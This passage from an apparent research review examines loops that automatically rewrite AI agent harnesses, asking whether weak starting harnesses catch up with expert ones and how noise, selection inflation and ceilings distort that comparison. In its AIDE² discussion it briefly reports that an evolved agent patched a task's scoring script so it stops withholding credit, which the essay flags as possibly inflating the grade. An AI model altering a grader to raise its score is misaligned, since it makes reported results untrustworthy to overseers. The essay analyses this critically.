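The paper calls the tasks in the last column held-out, but the loop uses them to decide which edits to keep. It accepts an edit only if the score rises on at least one of the two sets of tasks and falls on neither. This rule comes close to selecting for improvement on both sets, so a fair test of the finished harnesses would need a third set.

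The evidence that lower starting scores go with larger gains is also mixed. Qwen, which had the lowest starting score, gained by far the most on the tasks that informed the proposals. On the other tasks, MiniMax gained the most, and Qwen gained about as much as GLM-5. *HarnessX* reports larger gains where starting scores are lower. In both papers, however, the starting scores differ because the models differ, not the starting harnesses. A weak model may gain more because it needs more help from its harness, so these results are little evidence of whether one model would reach the same score from two different starting harnesses.

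The *Self-Harness* results show that the same starting harness can lead to different finished ones, so the starting harness didn't determine what the loop added. The edits for MiniMax made the agent create required output files earlier, while those for GLM-5 helped it keep environment settings between shell commands. *Self-Harness* attributes such differences to each model's weaknesses, although chance could also make runs differ.

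### Six simple starts and one expert start

An appendix to Lin and colleagues' paper has the most direct test of a stronger start. They ran seven searches on Video-MME, each with 50 iterations and three proposals per iteration. Six began with simple harnesses that show the model 16 frames from each video. The seventh began with Adaptive Keyframe Sampling, an expert-designed method, which here chose 32 frames by their relevance to the question. All seven searches used the same model and loop, but three of the simple runs could edit how the harness selected frames as well as how it retrieved them.

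The expert harness began 4.0 points ahead on held-out questions. The table compares it with the simple starts. The iteration counts for the simple starts come from the three runs that, like the expert run, could edit only retrieval.

| | Expert start | Simple starts |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration at which the search score reached 70% | 2 | 4 to 15 |
| Iteration at which the search score reached 72% | 7 | 21 to 45 |
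| Final held-out score | 68.2% | 64.8% to 68.3% |
| Frames per question in the final harness | 36 | 14 to 25 |

The expert start saved time early on. The retrieval-only runs from simple starts took 4 to 18 iterations to pass the expert harness's starting search score. By the end, the best run from a simple start had caught up. On held-out questions, editing added 1.1 points to the expert harness, an increase small enough to be chance, and 1.4 to 5.8 points to the simple ones.

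Lin and colleagues conclude that a stronger start mainly shortens the search. But the final scores are also consistent with a lasting advantage. The expert run finished 0.1 points behind the best of the six simple runs and 0.8 and 1.5 points ahead of the next two. It led the other three by more, with a maximum lead of 3.4 points. Its average lead over all six was therefore between 1.4 and 2.1 points, or about 35% to 50% of the original gap.

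A weak start can catch up when a run goes well, but the typical weak start in this experiment did not fully catch up. With only one expert run, it is unclear how much of the remaining lead was luck. The simple runs finished up to 3.5 points apart, and a second expert run might have differed from the first by a similar amount.

The larger number of frames makes the cause harder to identify. The expert harness already used 32 frames, so the early-experience trap could not keep it from adding them. But the final harnesses also differed in how much video they showed the model, and the expert one used more computation to answer each question. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of starting harness the same number of frames, or the same amount of computation per question.

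Several of the best results in these experiments were close to 68%, which was not the model's limit, though it might look like the shared ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe. Lin and colleagues also built a loop that tests each mechanism separately before combining the successful ones, and its harnesses averaged 70.1% on the same held-out questions with the same model. The runs near 68% may have reached the limit of what they could change, or of what their loop could find.

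### From a pared-down agent past an engineered one

The most prominent example of a weak start overtaking human engineering is Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² run. Its research agent improves code for a measurable goal, such as a more accurate machine learning model or a faster algorithm. An outer loop rewrites the research agent, runs each new version on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps it if its average grade is higher than the current version's. The grades come from data that the research agent doesn't see while it works, and every version gets the same amount of money to spend on each task.

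The run began with AIDE₀, a pared-down version of the older agent AIDE. The researchers removed the parts specific to machine learning because the new tasks were more varied. AIDE₀ kept a tree of candidate solutions but always built on the one with the highest score. It also put the full history of earlier attempts into each prompt for a new or improved solution, so its prompts grew longer as it worked.

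Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the company's human-engineered agent. Two more runs of the same procedure also improved on AIDE₀, but one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

At this pace, search can make up for a weak start, but slowly. About one proposal in 14 succeeded, and each success raised the grade by 0.011 on average. A starting harness graded 0.05 lower would therefore have needed about 66 more proposals, or a little over five more days, to catch up. This estimate is rough because it assumes a steady rate of improvement, and because choosing the highest of many noisy grades makes the gains look larger than they are.

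The final agent, AIDE₈₅, fixes both of AIDE₀'s main weaknesses. It divides its effort among five strategies for drafting solutions, and every five steps it tries improving the best solution with a different strategy. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on two of the test benchmarks. Some of AIDE₀'s attempts ended early because their prompts grew too long for the model, but AIDE₈₅ had no such failures. Defects like this leave clear evidence in the logs, so they are probably among the easiest for search to repair.

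One of the changes in AIDE₈₅ is a patch that stops one task's scoring script from withholding all credit when a single test case fails. The patch corrects a real fault, but it could also raise the grade without making the agent better at research. If the human-engineered agent had no such patch, part of the difference between 0.778 and 0.749 may come from the script.

Results on four outside benchmarks avoid this problem because none of them influenced which versions the loop kept. Higher is better in every column, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

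| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the start | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇, from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅, the final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
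| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent did better than AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. Whether the improvement made up for a weak start depends on the benchmark. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₀ was already level with the human-engineered agent, so there was no deficit to make up. On the weather benchmark, which has one task and three attempts per agent, the starting gap was smaller than the uncertainty.

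On the other two benchmarks, the starting scaffold was clearly weaker than the human-engineered agent. It trailed by 4.6 points on FML-Bench, where the final agent finished level. On MLE-Bench it trailed by 0.030, and the final agent finished 0.014 ahead, which is about one standard error. These two results are good evidence that search can bring a weak start up to the level of an existing, well-engineered agent.

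However, the proposer in this run was the human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Two years of engineering therefore contributed to every proposal, even though the code being edited was simple. Someone who had only AIDE₀ could not have carried out the same run. The researchers also all work for Weco AI, which developed the human-engineered agent and uses it in production.

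No reported run used the human-engineered agent as its starting harness. The main run and its two repeats began with AIDE₀, and a later test of different proposers began with AIDE₄₇. The comparison is therefore between a weak starting harness after 99 proposals and a strong one that had not been through the search.

Weco AI would have to run the same loop several times from the human-engineered agent to learn whether the starting harness mattered. If those runs also finished near 0.78, the weak start would have made the loop take longer but had little effect on its final score. If they reached 0.82, the loop would have scored lower than it could have by starting from the engineers' agent, even though it beat that agent.

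## The case that search adds little to what the model can already do

A weak starting harness can improve a great deal without the loop discovering anything. Suppose a model can fix most of the bugs it sees, but its harness crashes whenever a command prints too much text. Almost any edit that stops the crashes will raise the score sharply, and the new score will mostly reflect ability the model already had. On this view, runs that start from very different harnesses soon reach the limit of the model's ability and stop improving, so neither the starting harness nor the search has much effect on the final score.

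The same view includes a claim about measurement. A loop tries the same tasks many times and keeps the best result, so part of its reported gain could appear even if every edit were useless. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. To show that a loop has found a better harness, researchers therefore have to compare the loop with plain retrying.

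### Retrying against editing the harness

Wang and colleagues made this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same minimal harness, which gives the model a shell tool and nothing else, and could make five attempts at each task. The four methods were:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the unedited harness and picks one.
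- **Sequential refinement** also leaves the harness alone, but gives the model a summary of its previous attempt.
- **Harness evolution** is an improvement loop of the kind discussed so far. It rewrites one harness for all the tasks after each round of attempts.
- **Harness scaling** rewrites the harness separately for each task.

In one condition, the methods had no access to the tasks' unit tests, so the model had to judge its own attempts. In the other, the methods used the test results to guide revisions and identify successful attempts. The table gives averages over the three models.

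| Method | Without tests: final answer correct | With tests: solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, unedited harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt only) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the unedited harness. With tests, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 67.6% to 79.0%, but retrying reached 82.0%. When Wang and colleagues scored the selected harness on single attempts, it solved 69.7% of tasks, only 2.1 points more than the starting harness, so most of the apparent gain came from having five attempts.

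The result is closer to a tie than a defeat for harness evolution, because nearly all of the deficit comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with harness evolution and 74.1% with parallel sampling. For the two stronger models, the averages were almost identical, at about 86%. The gap was also small when Claude Opus 4.6 had double the budget, at ten attempts. Harness evolution then solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, and parallel sampling solved 88.7%.

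The proposer made sensible edits, such as telling the agent to produce its output files early and to copy fragile data before changing it. When written advice stopped helping, the proposer added code that warned the agent about its remaining turns or blocked it from finishing without the required files. Harness scaling produced narrower edits, which recorded facts such as the exact version of a program to install or the correct way to count tokens in one dataset. Wang and colleagues observe that a competent agent could often work out such facts within a single attempt. Saving them helped the agent succeed more reliably on tasks the model could nearly solve anyway, but a core of hard tasks remained unsolved.

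### What carries over to new tasks

One good objection to comparing harness evolution with retries on the same tasks is that a finished harness can be reused, whereas retrying takes five attempts on every new task and requires a way to recognise a success. In Wang and colleagues' held-out experiment, the loop used 45 tasks for search and 10 for choosing the final harness. Five rounds on all 55 tasks would take 275 attempts. If the finished harness then did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five, it would save four attempts per task and make up for those 275 after about 70 new tasks.

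On the 34 held-out tasks, the finished harness did no better on average than the starting one, with both scoring 63.2%. The score rose from 63.3% to 64.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% for GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. With twice the search budget, the Claude score ended at 63.0%, slightly below its start. Although the starting harness was about as bare as a working harness can be, it left surprisingly little room for improvement.

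But the held-out test was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Two runs on 34 tasks give 68 attempts per model, so the 1.4-point drop is a difference of one success. With all three models pooled, the standard error of the change would be nearly five points if the attempts were independent. It is probably somewhat smaller because both harnesses faced the same tasks, but the test could still have missed a true gain of five points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses a much larger test, developing its harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and scoring it on the other 450.

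Wang and colleagues also tested only one loop design for harness evolution. Xu and colleagues compared several on held-out tasks and found that the choice of loop mattered and that more search did not reliably give better harnesses. Two existing loops, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, produced a harness that scored below the starting one in half of their 24 combinations of loop, harness and benchmark, by about ten points at worst. Xu and colleagues' own loop, which made fewer attempts but checked its edits carefully, had the best or joint-best score in eight of its twelve pairings of harness and benchmark, with one twenty-fourth of the budget of Self-Harness.

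### Simple baselines for searching over programs

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether elaborate search systems beat much simpler ones on four kinds of problem. The first baseline samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a few that ran successfully, chosen without regard to score, and asks for another batch.

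With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat the search system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and batch sampling did so on six. Each sampling method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten combinatorial optimisation problems. In ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling beat AIDE in only two, while batch sampling beat it in six. These results are evidence against complicated search, but they don't show that iteration is useless, because batch sampling is also iterative. In the competitions, seeing earlier programs seems to have helped.

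Their most relevant experiment compared three methods of designing harnesses for answering questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. The methods were independent sampling and two search systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve. All three chose harnesses that did worse on new questions than majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The chosen harnesses scored more than ten points lower on the new questions than on those used for selection, while majority voting scored about five points lower.

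Noise could explain the extra loss. Each harness answered 30 questions three times, and repeat-sampling figures from Gideoni and colleagues imply that such a score has a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points. If 50 harnesses were equally good, the highest score would still be about five points above their true average, so a loop could show a five-point gain without improving anything.

When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising harnesses before choosing one, independent sampling yielded a harness that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. So the model could already write a good harness, and the main difficulty had been recognising it among the others. This result fits the view that search mostly draws out what the model can already do, though it also shows that careful selection can help a lot.

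The largest improvement on one of the mathematical problems came from changing what the methods could search. The original formulation let programs adjust three coefficients of a function, and every method reached 0.3521, beating the previous record of 0.3523 (lower is better). After the researchers allowed a larger class of functions and made the calculation more stable, every method reached 0.3482. For a harness, the equivalent would be letting the loop edit more of the code, such as the framework that Xu and colleagues kept fixed.

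### Endpoints that agree because of the proposer's habits

Runs from different starting harnesses may reach similar scores because they found the best harness for the model, or because the proposer usually makes the same changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied the habits of a proposer by removing selection. They had a language model repeatedly change a short program for steering an agent around a grid, and they accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program.

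The researchers used 50 differently worded instructions and three initial programs of different sizes, which gave 150 chains of 300 changes each. For every program they recorded a skeleton, a version that keeps the structure of conditions and loops but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, and the median was about 10. A traditional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143.

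The size of the initial program had only a modest effect on how many different programs a chain produced. The wording of the instruction and the choice of model mattered much more. Totals ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 250 across instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301 programs with 225 skeletons. The comparison between models is less certain because each model had only one chain per instruction.

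Gurkan and colleagues counted how many forms each chain visited, but not whether chains from different initial programs visited the same forms. Their count therefore cannot show that the model pulls every program towards the same few designs. A chain that stays with one skeleton may have kept the structure of its initial program, which would make the start more important. This is a serious possibility, because under one instruction, 30 chains from the same initial program averaged only 1.7 skeletons each. Comparing the skeletons reached from different initial programs would show which explanation is right.

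A proposer's habits could make runs from different starting harnesses end at the same score. Suppose a proposer nearly always adds three things to a harness: a limit on the length of command output, a limit on running time, and a check before the agent finishes. A weak starting harness has none of these and a strong one has all three. The weak harness improves until it has them too, the strong one barely changes, and both runs end at the same score. A harness that uses several cooperating agents could still be much better, but this proposer never tries one. The shared score would then reflect a limit of the proposer, and a different proposer might raise both scores.

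Something similar happened in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, where four models edited copies of the same 49-line harness. Within two rounds, all four had added limits on output and running time and a way of shortening long conversations. The proposer's instructions suggested skills, memory and subagents as possible additions, but none of the finished harnesses included them. The models may share habits, or they may all have sensibly fixed the same obvious faults in the starting harness. Gurkan and colleagues' chains had no scores to steer the model away from its habits, so a real loop may explore more widely.

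### Gains from repairing faults

The same 49-line harness also produced some of the better evidence that improvements can carry over to held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on five benchmarks rose from 55.7% with the starting harness to 60.6% with the one it wrote for itself, and all three runs gained more than 4.5 points. GLM-5.3 improved by a similar amount, from 53.8% to 59.0%, and the 95% confidence intervals for both models' gains excluded zero. On 29 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Wang and colleagues had found almost no change, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%.

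These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that a loop helps only by allowing extra attempts, because the final harness did not get several tries at each held-out task and keep the best. But most of the improvement with GPT-5.6 Sol is still consistent with the idea that the model was under-used, because it came almost entirely from tasks that had previously ended in an error or run out of time, and the share of wrong answers didn't fall.

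One fault with an especially large effect was that the starting harness put no limit on command output, so a broad search through a large collection of documents could return tens of millions of characters and end the attempt. This happened on 65 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions that the loop had never used. The finished harness cut the output short, and the model answered 57 of those 65 correctly. The benchmark score rose from 34% to 90%. On four other benchmarks that the loop had not used, the average gain was only 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

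The two weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished 9.2 points below its score with the starting harness. Luna's harness deleted too much of the conversation, including users' requests, and the model responded to the resulting failures by keeping even less. A capable model may need only a few repairs to do well, but the proposer has to identify the right ones.

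Repair doesn't account for all of the gains. With GLM-5.3, more than half of the gain came from tasks that the agent had previously finished normally but answered incorrectly. The AIDE² results on outside benchmarks are also hard to explain by repeated attempts, since the initial and final agents had the same spending limit per task.

### Search that finds what prompting does not

An experiment on controllers for a 5G radio network gives a cleaner comparison between search and asking the model repeatedly. A controller divides limited capacity among four groups of users as their signal quality changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the controllers as Python programs, and a simulator scored them. Each method had ten runs and could propose 64 programs in each.

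Prompting alone sampled 64 programs independently and kept the best. Evolution from scratch sampled 16, then used the other 48 proposals to improve earlier programs over 12 rounds. The remaining methods used the same evolutionary loop but started from one of five given programs. All the evolutionary methods kept improving as they used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first few programs.

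The middle column below shows the initial program's worst score on the 16 simulated signal patterns used for search. The last column shows the final program's average score on 200 new patterns, with the standard deviation across ten runs. Because the two columns use different measures, the difference between them is not the gain.

| Method | Initial score on search patterns | Final score on new patterns |
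|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0.158 ± 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | none | 0.327 ± 0.192 |
| Evolution from fixed signal thresholds | −0.048 | 0.529 ± 0.219 |
| Evolution from a short greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 ± 0.081 |
| Evolution from a program found by prompting | 0.297 | 0.436 ± 0.104 |
| Evolution from a human expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 ± 0.045 |
| Evolution from an earlier search's best program | 0.678 | 0.712 ± 0.007 |

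Evolution from scratch scored about twice as high as prompting alone, a difference of roughly two standard errors. Both used the same model and the same number of proposals, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. Search also improved on the expert's rule, which scored 0.613 unmodified on the new patterns.

The initial program also mattered a great deal. Evolution from scratch finished well below the unedited expert rule. But a higher initial score did not always lead to a better result. The 40-line greedy program overtook the 134-line program found by prompting, which began with a higher score. The two programs also differed in content, so length may not be the reason.

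Some of the given programs' advantage came from information that evolution from scratch lacked. The fixed-threshold program contained a formula, missing from the task prompt, that relates signal quality to network speed, so the loop could use it from the first step. The best program from an earlier search also benefited from proposals made before the 64 that the comparison counted. A starting harness can carry useful information in the same way, although these were programs for one problem and not agent harnesses.

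A simpler version with two groups of users suggests that search tuned a rule the model already knew. When the prompt described the network with confidence, 13 of 20 initial programs included a rule for releasing capacity from users whose signal had almost vanished. But none of the prompts led the model to put the threshold in the right place, because that depended on how this particular network behaved. Search found a working threshold by testing programs in the simulator.

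### Tasks with more room for search

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they moved from command-line tasks to unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent must discover each game's rules and goals by playing, and agents score higher for finishing levels in fewer moves. The agents started from VISTA*, a well-developed harness for visual games with its memory features switched off. In some runs the harness stayed fixed. In others the agent could write its own notes, either alone or along with tools and instructions.

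| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Each agent had up to 2,000 moves per game. With Claude Opus 4.8, the fully editable harness did better than the fixed one on 19 of the 25 games and worse on four. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly misread small symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 moves.

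The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, a set of longer games and simulations. Starting from the companies' own coding harnesses, editing raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Both methods had 12 hours on EdgeBench, but on ARC-AGI-3 the equal budget covered only moves in the game, so agents that wrote tools could do extra computation between moves without using it up. Some of the large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from that computation.

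All of these game results measure how well an agent adapts its harness to the game it is playing, not whether the finished harness would help with a new game. They do suggest that a strong model with a good starting harness can still gain from changing it, but that gain can disappear as models improve. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on the same 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5, using only the version that edits its memory.

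The claim that search adds little holds best on command-line and coding tasks that a strong model can already mostly solve with a shell. On these tasks, a few repairs to the harness may bring most of the possible improvement, and retrying the task can work as well as editing the harness further when tests can identify a correct answer. Starting harnesses that differ only in faults of this kind should end up performing similarly, provided the proposer can find and fix those faults. The claim is much weaker for unfamiliar games and for controllers that depend on measurements of a particular system, because the search loop can supply information the model did not have.

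## Whether the starting gap really closes: noise, ceilings and budgets

The starting gap should last if the start largely determines the final result. It should close if search makes up for a weak start, or if every harness soon reaches the model's limit. Researchers usually check by comparing final scores from a weak and a strong start. This comparison can mislead, because the scores can converge while the harnesses remain unequal, or stay apart for reasons unrelated to the start. Both errors can occur whether or not the techniques the proposer added were new to it.

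### What a search score contains

An improvement loop chooses between harnesses by their scores on the search tasks. Lin and colleagues write such a score as a sum of three parts:

V(H) = μ(H) + S(H) + e(H)

Here μ(H) is the accuracy that harness H would reach on new questions, S(H) is any extra fit that helps only on the search questions, and e(H) is the chance error from using this particular set of questions. To judge a candidate H, the loop subtracts the score of the incumbent, H*. The result, which Lin and colleagues call the verdict, is

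V(H) − V(H*) = [μ(H) − μ(H*)] + [S(H) − S(H*)] + [e(H) − e(H*)]

The first bracket is the true gain, Δ. The second is the difference in fit, which we can shorten to S. The third would average zero if the incumbent were a random harness, but it became the incumbent by scoring highest, and high scorers tend to have had good luck. Its chance error is therefore positive on average, by an amount ω that Lin and colleagues call champion inflation. The third bracket then equals −ω plus a remainder ε that does average zero, so

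verdict = Δ + S − ω + ε

Lin and colleagues put ω at about one point on Video-MME. So a candidate that is truly one point better than the incumbent, and no better fitted to the search questions, will show no gain on average.

The size of ε depends on how many answers an edit changes. Each changed answer moves the score up or down by one question in 450. If n answers change and gains and losses are equally likely, the standard deviation is √n / 450. Edits to frame retrieval alone changed about 20 answers, which gives a standard deviation of 1.0 points. When the loop could edit all six kinds of mechanism in the harness, even an edit to a single one changed about 48 answers, or 1.5 points, because later stages depend on earlier ones. The larger search space also reduced the average number of evaluations for each combination of mechanisms from 3.5 to 1.7, and the loop then missed more than four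 in five real one-point improvements.

This could make a starting gap close for the wrong reason. An expert harness usually has more interacting parts than a minimal one, so verdicts on its edits should be noisier. A run from the expert harness could then stall because the loop fails to recognise improvements, while a run from the minimal harness keeps finding large, obvious ones. This remains an inference, because Lin and colleagues varied what the loop could edit, not how elaborate the starting harness was.

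The fit term can also make a gap appear closed when it isn't. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, editing raised the search score by 8.5 points, from 66.2% to 74.7%, but the held-out score by only 5.0 points, from 63.4% to 68.4%. The other 3.5 points came from fit and luck. If the loop had also received an expert harness and returned it unedited, that harness would have gained nothing from fitting or selection. It could therefore be 3.5 points better than the edited one on new questions and still score no higher on the search questions.

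What the proposer can see partly determines how much of a search gain carries over to held-out questions. Lin and colleagues tested this in 27 runs on LongVideoBench, another set of questions about videos. When the proposer saw only which answers were right and counts such as the number of frames used, each extra point a harness scored on the search questions came with 0.54 extra points on held-out ones. When the proposer could also read the questions and watch the videos, this fell to 0.30.

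Testing on held-out tasks removes both the extra fit and the champion inflation, because those tasks played no part in writing or choosing the harness. The scores still contain ordinary measurement error, about one point on Lin and colleagues' 2,250 held-out questions, and they still vary between runs.

### The best of 100 equal candidates

Champion inflation can be large even when all candidates are equally good. Suppose a loop scores 100 equally good harnesses, each with independent, normally distributed error. The highest error is below x standard deviations only if all 100 errors are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single error. This probability is one half at x = 2.46, so the median highest error is 2.46 standard deviations. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.51, because the distribution of the highest error has a longer upper tail.

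The winner therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 10 candidates the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2, so most of the inflation appears early in a search. On 450 questions, a single score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, which would make the best of 100 look five points too good. The inflation Lin and colleagues found is much smaller, mainly because their harnesses answered the same questions and agreed on most of them, and errors that all candidates share don't favor any one of them.

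Champion inflation matters most when only one of the agents being compared came from a search. In the main AIDE² run, the best of up to 100 graded agents scored 0.778, while the human-engineered agent, which was not selected this way, scored 0.749. If 100 agents were all as good as the human-engineered one and their grades varied independently with a standard deviation of only 0.012, chance alone would be expected to put the best of them 0.03 ahead of it. The gains on outside benchmarks show that AIDE² found real improvements, but the difference in grades is weak evidence that its final agent was better than the human-engineered one.

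Rescoring the winner on new tasks removes the inflation. Running the same number of candidates from both starts also helps, because selection then inflates both winners' scores, although not always equally.

### Low starting scores rise on their own

A harness that scores low tends to score higher the next time it is measured, even if nobody edits it, because part of the low score was bad luck that is unlikely to repeat. This effect, called regression to the mean, produces the same pattern as weak starts catching up.

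Let X₀ be a harness's measured starting score, the sum of its true score and an error e₀. Let X₁ be a second measurement with a new error e₁. If the harness hasn't changed, the apparent gain is X₁ − X₀ = e₁ − e₀. A positive e₀ raises the starting score and lowers the gain by the same amount, so the two must be negatively correlated. If true scores vary between harnesses with standard deviation τ and both errors have standard deviation σ, then

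- each extra point of starting score lowers the expected gain by σ² / (τ² + σ²) points
- the correlation between starting score and gain is −σ / √(2(τ² + σ²))

Suppose τ and σ are both five points. An error of that size is realistic, since a single attempt at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a standard error of about five points. The correlation is then −0.5. If a harness is measured at ten points below average, its expected true score is only five points below, so a second measurement will be five points higher on average. Likewise, a harness measured at ten points above average will score five points lower on average. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10, so ρ, the share of the starting gap that remains, is 50% even though neither harness changed.

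Noise alone would therefore produce part of the pattern that *HarnessX* reported, in which lower starting scores were followed by larger gains. The bias is worst when researchers choose two starting harnesses because their scores were far apart. They can avoid it by choosing the harnesses with one set of attempts and measuring the starting gap with a fresh set.

Regression to the mean cannot explain every closing gap. A difference of 18 points on several hundred tasks is far too large to be mostly luck. Regression to the mean is most likely to mislead when the starting gap is only a few points, and a small error in measuring that gap also has a large effect on ρ. If the true gaps are 4 points at the start and 2 at the end, ρ is 50%. Measuring the starting gap as 3 or 5 points would change ρ to 67% or 40%.

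### How a ceiling hides a difference

Suppose a harness with skill a solves a task of difficulty d with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))). This standard curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. Let two harnesses differ in skill by one unit, attempt tasks of equal difficulty, and each gain three units from editing:

| | Weaker harness | Stronger harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
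| Before editing | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| After editing | 92% | 97% | 5 points |

The stronger harness is still one unit ahead, but about four-fifths of the gap in score has closed. A reader who looked only at the scores would conclude that the weaker harness had nearly caught up, even though it still fails more than twice as often.

A benchmark can have this ceiling effect at scores well below 100%. If any working harness solves 70 of 100 tasks, and no harness can solve another 20 with the given model, only the remaining ten can distinguish two harnesses. If one harness solves eight of those ten and the other solves four, they score 78% and 74%, a difference that could easily be noise. Results for individual tasks would show where the two harnesses differ, and a set of harder tasks would show whether the difference grows.

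This ceiling differs from the one Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue for, where the model's weights limit what any harness can achieve. The starting gap really has closed if two runs reach that limit, but it may remain if they only reach the highest score the benchmark can measure.

### Tasks selected because harnesses affect them

One response to ceilings is to keep only the tasks on which a better harness improves performance. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to compare how well language models improve harnesses for web search, office work and general agent tasks.

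They first had four models improve a harness on 320 separate tasks, which produced 73 versions, and picked 12 varied ones. They then ran those 12 on 2,329 candidate tasks from five existing benchmarks. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the 12 harnesses' scores on it and their average scores on all the other tasks. A high correlation means that harnesses that do better overall also do better on that task. They dropped the 397 tasks whose correlation was zero or negative, grouped the rest by difficulty, and kept the most responsive ones in each group. The final benchmark has 160 tasks for search and 448 for the held-out test.

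The selection left more room for improvement. On GDPval, a benchmark of office work, the 12 harnesses averaged 80% over all candidate tasks but 50% over the selected ones. The selected tasks are also unusual by design, so starting gaps and gains should both be larger on them than on ordinary tasks. A five-point gain on Evo-Bench might be much smaller in everyday use.

The choice of the 12 harnesses could bias the results further. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced them, and the first three also took the top three places when Huang and colleagues compared nine models. If a task becomes easier only with a feature that none of the 12 harnesses has, such as a specialised procedure for checking spreadsheets, scores on that task would correlate little with overall quality, and the selection would probably drop it. Human engineers who had built that feature would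 then get no credit for it, while the kinds of improvement these models tend to make would count in full. The ranking may still be right, since the 12 harnesses were developed on different tasks and the same three models may be the best proposers. Repeating the selection with harnesses written by people, or by models outside the comparison, would test for the bias.

Twelve harnesses are also a small sample for estimating a correlation. If a task had no connection to harness quality, its estimated correlation would still vary by about 0.30 either side of zero, so roughly half of such tasks would pass the first filter. Huang and colleagues report average correlations of 0.26 to 0.39 for the five sources. Some tasks must therefore look more responsive than they are, which is champion inflation in the choice of tasks.

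With these cautions, the main result is relevant to whether starting gaps close. Every run started from a harness with only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer, and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to attempt the tasks. The human-engineered comparison used a separate framework for each of the three areas.

| Tasks | Minimal start | Best result after editing | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
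| Search | 11.7 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office | 38.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

The best run, with GPT-5.6 Sol as proposer, closed 93% of the gap to the human-engineered harnesses. About four-fifths of its gain came from the search tasks, where the minimal harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and GPT-5.6 Sol built some. On office tasks, even the best proposer closed only 60% of a much smaller gap. On general tasks, two models beat the human-engineered harness, which Huang and colleagues call a milestone. However, the winning margin of 3.1 points is only two of the 64 tasks, and each proposer had only one run. The best values in the first three rows are inflated because each is the highest of nine.

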